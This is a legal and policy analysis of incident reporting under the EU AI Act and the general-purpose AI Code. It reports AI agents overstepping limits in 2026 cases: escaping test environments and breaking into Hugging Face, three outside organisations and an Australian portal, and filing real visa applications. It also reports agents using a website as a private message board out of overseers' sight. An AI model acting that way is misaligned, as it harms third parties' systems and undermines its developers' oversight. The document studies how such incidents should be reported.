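The European Commission seeks alignment with the OECD's 2025 common reporting framework, which lists 29 criteria for describing AI incidents. These cover the harm, the people affected, the economic context, the data, the model and the system's task. The framework is meant to make incidents comparable across countries and sets no legal deadlines. The Article 73 template does not match it closely and has no separate fields for industry, severity or type of AI model, so researchers would have to extract these from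 each provider's description. The list in Measure 9.2 is closer to the framework on the model's role and goes into more detail on inputs and failed safeguards, but it also lacks standard categories.

### Overlap with other reporting laws

Where another EU reporting law already covers an incident, often only infringements of fundamental rights remain reportable under Article 73. The Commission applies this limit as follows:

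| Law | Report under that law | What remains under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | Significant actual or potential disruption of essential services, within 24 hours | Fundamental rights only |
| NIS2, on cybersecurity | Significant incidents: warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within a month of that notification | Fundamental rights only |
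| DORA, on digital resilience in finance | Major IT incidents | Fundamental rights only, for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| Medical-device regulations | Serious incidents with devices | Fundamental rights only |
| Laws on lifts, toys and similar products | Depends on the product | All serious incidents, so possibly two reports |

If diagnostic software misreads a scan and the patient dies, its maker reports the death under the medical-device rules and does not have to report it under Article 73. The cases that must still be reported under Article 73 are unlike ordinary malfunctions. The Commission's examples include a system that rations electricity using a proxy for household income and systematically cuts power to low-income areas, and an insurance tool that infers genetic conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises premiums.

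The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argued that this arrangement prevents redundant procedures and ensures legal certainty. It does reduce paperwork, but the AI regulator may never receive a report of the most serious failures in hospitals and power grids. The Commission's "large scale" test then limits which of the remaining rights cases must be reported.

The claim about legal certainty is harder to accept, because the Commission contradicts itself on critical infrastructure. In paragraphs 17 and 18 of the draft, it treats a disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the Act if the disruption is irreversible and an AI system caused it. Paragraph 18 applies this even if the provider only learns that its customer has reported the disruption, and paragraph 22 adds the two-day deadline. But in paragraphs 57 and 60, the Commission says that for AI used in critical infrastructure,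 such as water, gas and electricity, providers have to report only violations of fundamental rights.

Treating the disruption as a serious incident that nobody has to report would reconcile the passages, but it would also make paragraph 18 pointless and limit the two-day deadline for infrastructure almost entirely to AI in regulated products.

Article 73(9) of the Act suggests a better answer, because it limits the duty for *providers* that are subject to equivalent reporting laws. The Commission paraphrases this as if the AI system were subject to those laws. Under the Act's wording, an electricity company that develops its own grid-control system and already reports under NIS2 would have to report only incidents involving fundamental rights. A software supplier outside NIS2 and CER would still have to report an irreversible disruption within two days. This reading gives paragraph 18 a purpose,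 but the Commission would still have to correct paragraph 17, which concerns providers that have themselves reported under NIS2.

The Commission's passage on finance refers to AI systems that "are considered financial entities", which no AI system can be. It probably means systems whose provider is a bank or an insurer. A software company that sells credit-scoring tools to banks would then need to check its own status under DORA, rather than its customers'.

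The overlaps that the Commission left for later include those with the General Data Protection Regulation's rules on data breaches and with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents under that law since 11 September 2026. Companies therefore need the Commission to explain these overlaps before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

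### A recruitment tool in three countries

Suppose a Dutch software company launches a CV-screening tool in January 2028. The tool runs on another company's general-purpose model with systemic risk, and that company has signed the Code. A Belgian retailer uses the tool to hire staff in Belgium, France and Germany. On Monday 6 March, a manager notices that in all three countries the tool has been rejecting large numbers of qualified applicants because of their ethnicity.

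The retailer is the deployer. By Tuesday it must inform the software company and then the authorities. It should also suspend the tool, because Article 26(5) requires deployers to stop using a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk. It does not have to inform the model provider, and it may not know which model the tool uses.

The software company is the provider of the high-risk system. If it first learns of the problem on Tuesday, it probably has until Thursday 9 March to report. Exclusion by ethnicity is one of the Commission's examples of a serious incident. This case is probably also a widespread infringement, because the same operator is committing the same unlawful practice in three member states at once. The company would report to the Belgian, French and German authorities, presumably on three forms, since each form names one authority. It should tell them before changing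 the tool.

The two-day deadline might not apply. A lawyer could argue for the 15-day deadline on the grounds that discrimination against job applicants differs from the Commission's examples of collective interests, which are environmental protection, public health and democratic institutions. This argument is weak, because the Commission describes a collective interest as one shared by a group. If the tool had rejected only two or three people in each country, the company might not have to report at all, because the Commission requires a widespread infringement to qualify as a serious incident first.

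The company might also learn of the affected countries one at a time. It would have 15 days to report if it had evidence only from Belgium, but the two-day limit would apply if it found evidence from France and Germany a week later. The Commission does not say when those two days would begin. The sensible starting point is the day the company learns that the problem has spread.

The model provider may not learn of the rejections for some time. If the software company uses the model provider's reporting channel on 20 March, and the model provider then suspects that its model led to the rejections, it has until 4 April to report to the AI Office. Measure 9.3 allows 15 days for any infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, however many countries it affects. By then the national authorities will have had to act on the software company's report and notify the Commission, but they would not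 have learned from the form which model was involved.

This difference is hard to justify, since a discriminatory model could affect every hiring tool built on it. A model provider needs some time to find out whether the fault lies in its model or in the software company's instructions to it, but it could file an initial report first, as the software company has to. Article 55 still requires reporting "without undue delay", so a signatory that knows the cause on day two would be unwise to wait until day 15.

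If one company had made both the model and the tool, it would report to the AI Office under both duties, within two days for the tool and 15 days for the model. The AI Office would then have to inform the Dutch authority. The Belgian, French and German authorities would depend on the retailer's notice, because the amendments do not require the AI Office to pass the report on to them.

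## Whether incidents at AI companies in 2026 had to be reported

OpenAI probably had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it did. It probably did not have to report that its agents had used a German-language website as a message board. Whether it had to report its agents' use of RubyGems, a software registry, in May depends on disputed facts. These conclusions rest largely on the Code, which OpenAI signed. Under the Act alone, the company could have argued that it did not have to report any of the incidents.

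### What the companies disclosed

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment during a test of their cybersecurity skills and got into some of Hugging Face's systems, according to Bastians and Herbosch. OpenAI notified the AI Office, made the incident public and allowed an outside investigation. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

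OpenAI did not report the other two cases. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, describes the German-language website as an improvised discussion forum for the company's agents. The RubyGems case became public a week earlier, when independent security researchers wrote that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry and tried to exploit a newly discovered vulnerability. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the researchers' claim and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

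A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal incident report. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, treats that report as required by the Act. The spokesperson's statement does not establish whether it was, and Euractiv notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

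Anthropic had a case similar to the Hugging Face one. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), one of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a milder episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

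### Testing and unreleased models

The broadest objection to a reporting duty is that these models were still in testing, and the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

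An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a different view, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, so its case would qualify. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory.

The comparison explains why a regulator would want jurisdiction, but it does not show where the Act provides it. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been supplied to anyone. An accidental escape also fits badly under "testing in real world conditions", which the Act excludes from its research exemption. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory.

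The Commission has a better argument in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, whether before or after release. Suppose a company releases a model in March and tests a retrained version in June. If the June version escapes, the company cannot easily rely on the exemption, because on the Commission's reading the model has been on the market since March. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", and Commitment 9 has the same scope.

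This argument fails if the escaped model comes from a new pre-training run and the provider has not released any version of it. The duty probably covered OpenAI's internal-only research model if that model shared a base with a released one. Otherwise, the case for a duty depends more on the other models involved, and OpenAI's wording implies that there were some.

Andrš argues that keeping a model in-house does not necessarily put it out of scope. The Act's preamble gives this some support. Under Recital 97, the model rules should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A developer that relies on an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial products might not meet those conditions. This reasoning is harder to apply to a model that the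 developer only tests.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models in testing. Gori said the Act is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing on the market. Gori seems right, and the Commission has added to the uncertainty. If someone stole a model's weights during testing and never used them, the provider would have to report the theft under the lifecycle approach, but might not have to under the official's approach because the theft had no effect on the EU market. The two positions are compatible if the official was only describing enforcement priorities, but the Commission should clarify this in writing. Until it does, providers would be wise to follow the published guidelines rather than an anonymous remark to a journalist.

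*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA, discusses an OpenAI agent that breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal. Article 55 does not limit the reporting duty to incidents in the EU, so a serious breach in Australia could count. The official's test would exclude it unless it also affected the EU market. That would be a poor result for an early-warning system, since a model that breaks into a government portal in Australia could presumably break into one in the EU.

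### Whether the incidents were serious enough

Even if the duty covers testing, it applies only to serious incidents. The Hugging Face break-in did not obviously cause any of the four harms in Article 3(49). Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and there is no sign of irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure or of serious damage to property. An infringement of fundamental rights would be the easiest to establish if agents had exposed users' personal data in breach of EU law, but Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data.

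That leaves serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Code and the Commission's guidelines add to the Act's list. A signatory would fairly clearly have had to report the Hugging Face incident, because the Code covers breaches of other organisations' computers, and compromising part of a platform that other developers depend on is serious by any ordinary standard. OpenAI would have had five days to report it.

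If Meta's models had done the same thing, it would be less clear whether Meta had to report it. Meta did not sign the Code, and it could argue that the non-binding guidelines cover only attacks on its own model and servers. A company's duty to report a break-in may therefore depend on whether it signed a voluntary code, which makes little sense from the victim's point of view.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be. Fischer and Presta consider it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, because the four harms arguably do not cover the break-in and the guidelines are not binding. They cite Bastians and Herbosch in support, although that article's subtitle calls the incident reportable. Bastians and Herbosch's position is more convincing for a company that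 has signed the Code, while Fischer and Presta's doubts carry more weight for one that has not.

However, the Commission can fine OpenAI only for breaching the Act, not for breaking the commitments it made by signing the Code. If OpenAI had not reported the Hugging Face incident, the AI Office would still have had to show a breach of Article 55, but OpenAI would have lost its best defence, that it followed the Code.

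The table below applies the Code to the five cases, assuming it covers the models involved. None of the cases clearly caused a harm listed in Article 3(49).

| Case | Serious cybersecurity breach? | Report due from a signatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes |
| German-language website (OpenAI) | Doubtful, unless the agents seriously compromised the site | Probably not |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Not on OpenAI's account, possibly on the researchers' | Depends on the facts |
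| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Probably, depending on what the model accessed | Probably |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | No | No |

RubyGems is the hardest case. If the agents tried to exploit a vulnerability and failed, the event was a near miss that OpenAI did not have to report. If they succeeded, it could be a serious breach. OpenAI accepts that its agents used the registry, so its involvement is not in doubt. If it first learned of a possible breach from the researchers on 11 September, the five-day reporting period ended on 16 September, two days before Euractiv reported that no formal report had been made.

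OpenAI should have filed a short initial report anyway. The Code allows a signatory to record gaps in its information, and act legal points out that, under the Commission's template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could then have asked for the logs and compared the two accounts. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty rather narrowly. That interpretation is defensible for the German-language website, but less so for RubyGems.

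The website case may still point to a greater risk than its legal status suggests, because agents that find their own place to exchange messages are harder to supervise, even if the site's owner suffers little damage. Under the Code, such an event would at most be a near miss for OpenAI to consider in its own risk assessment.

### What the Commission has done

So far, the Commission has asked questions but has not announced formal proceedings against either company. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's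 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

In early September, before the researchers published their account of RubyGems, the Commission urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. OpenAI therefore had a recent reminder when it decided how to respond.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed in an interview that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that the Commission had previously acknowledged sending requests to more than 30 AI companies, which it did not name. Euronews linked the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic with the summer's break-ins and reported that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

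It is not clear whether these were new requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used, nearly the same topics Soares had listed in September when writing about the first round. However, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the requests dated from October and the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches. The AI Office may have sent a second round, or the press may have learned that the first one included both companies.

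The November questions were clearly about incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The first question suggests that the reporting system had still not given the AI Office a count of incidents four months after the Hugging Face break-in.

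Some press accounts claim more than the Commission's statements do. The summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the EU "is investigating" the two companies, and Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened an investigation. In December, a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

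The sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, so those proceedings might not be about reporting. Stanciuc notes that legal experts had already questioned whether the Act covers internal research. In such a case, the Commission would avoid the argument over what counts as a serious incident, but would still have to deal with the exemption for research.

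### How much companies should have to report

Fischer and Presta mainly criticize the fact that companies decide how, when and what to report. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that a Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test. Neither example shows a breach of EU law. But Article 55 also leaves the first decision about reporting to the provider, and the AI Office cannot review a decision it doesn't know about. According to Bot Mutiny, members of the Commission's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, have also raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported.

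On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, and announced an internal framework intended to speed up incident reporting. Faster disclosure would help, but an internal framework still lets the company choose what to disclose.

GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies a further gap in EU law, which does not require an independent investigation after an incident or require developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. An outside evaluator examined the Hugging Face case because OpenAI agreed. GovAI considers such voluntary investigations useful but says their limited scope left important questions unanswered.

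GovAI makes seven recommendations:

- require reports of near misses;
- cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
- make it easier to trace an agent to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly;
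- require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons.

The Code already does some of this for signatories. It covers the whole model lifecycle, requires them to keep records for five years and calls for them to report what they have done in response to an incident. The recommendation on tracing agents deserves more attention than it is likely to get, because a signatory's reporting period starts only when it learns its model was involved. If a victim cannot tell whose agent broke in, that period may not start for months.

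There is also a reasonable case for a narrow threshold. In its draft guidance on high-risk systems, the Commission worried that authorities would receive many reports of fundamental-rights infringements that require no action. Agents could create the same problem, since a company that runs thousands of them may record small boundary violations every day. Minor incidents, such as the 20 useless visa applications, do not need an urgent response from the Commission. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office needs more resources and technical expertise even for its current powers. A broad duty might also discourage companies from looking closely for incidents, since each discovery would create paperwork and legal risk.

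The argument about overload is weaker for models than for high-risk systems. The AI Office sent its first requests to a little over 30 companies, and some of them may not make models with systemic risk. A few dozen companies could each send it a short monthly list of near misses without overwhelming it, if urgent reports remained limited to serious incidents. Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems should always require an urgent report, even if the damage is unclear. Under this system, OpenAI would have had to report the RubyGems case promptly if it had reason to suspect a break-in, and Anthropic would have included the visa applications as one line on its monthly list.
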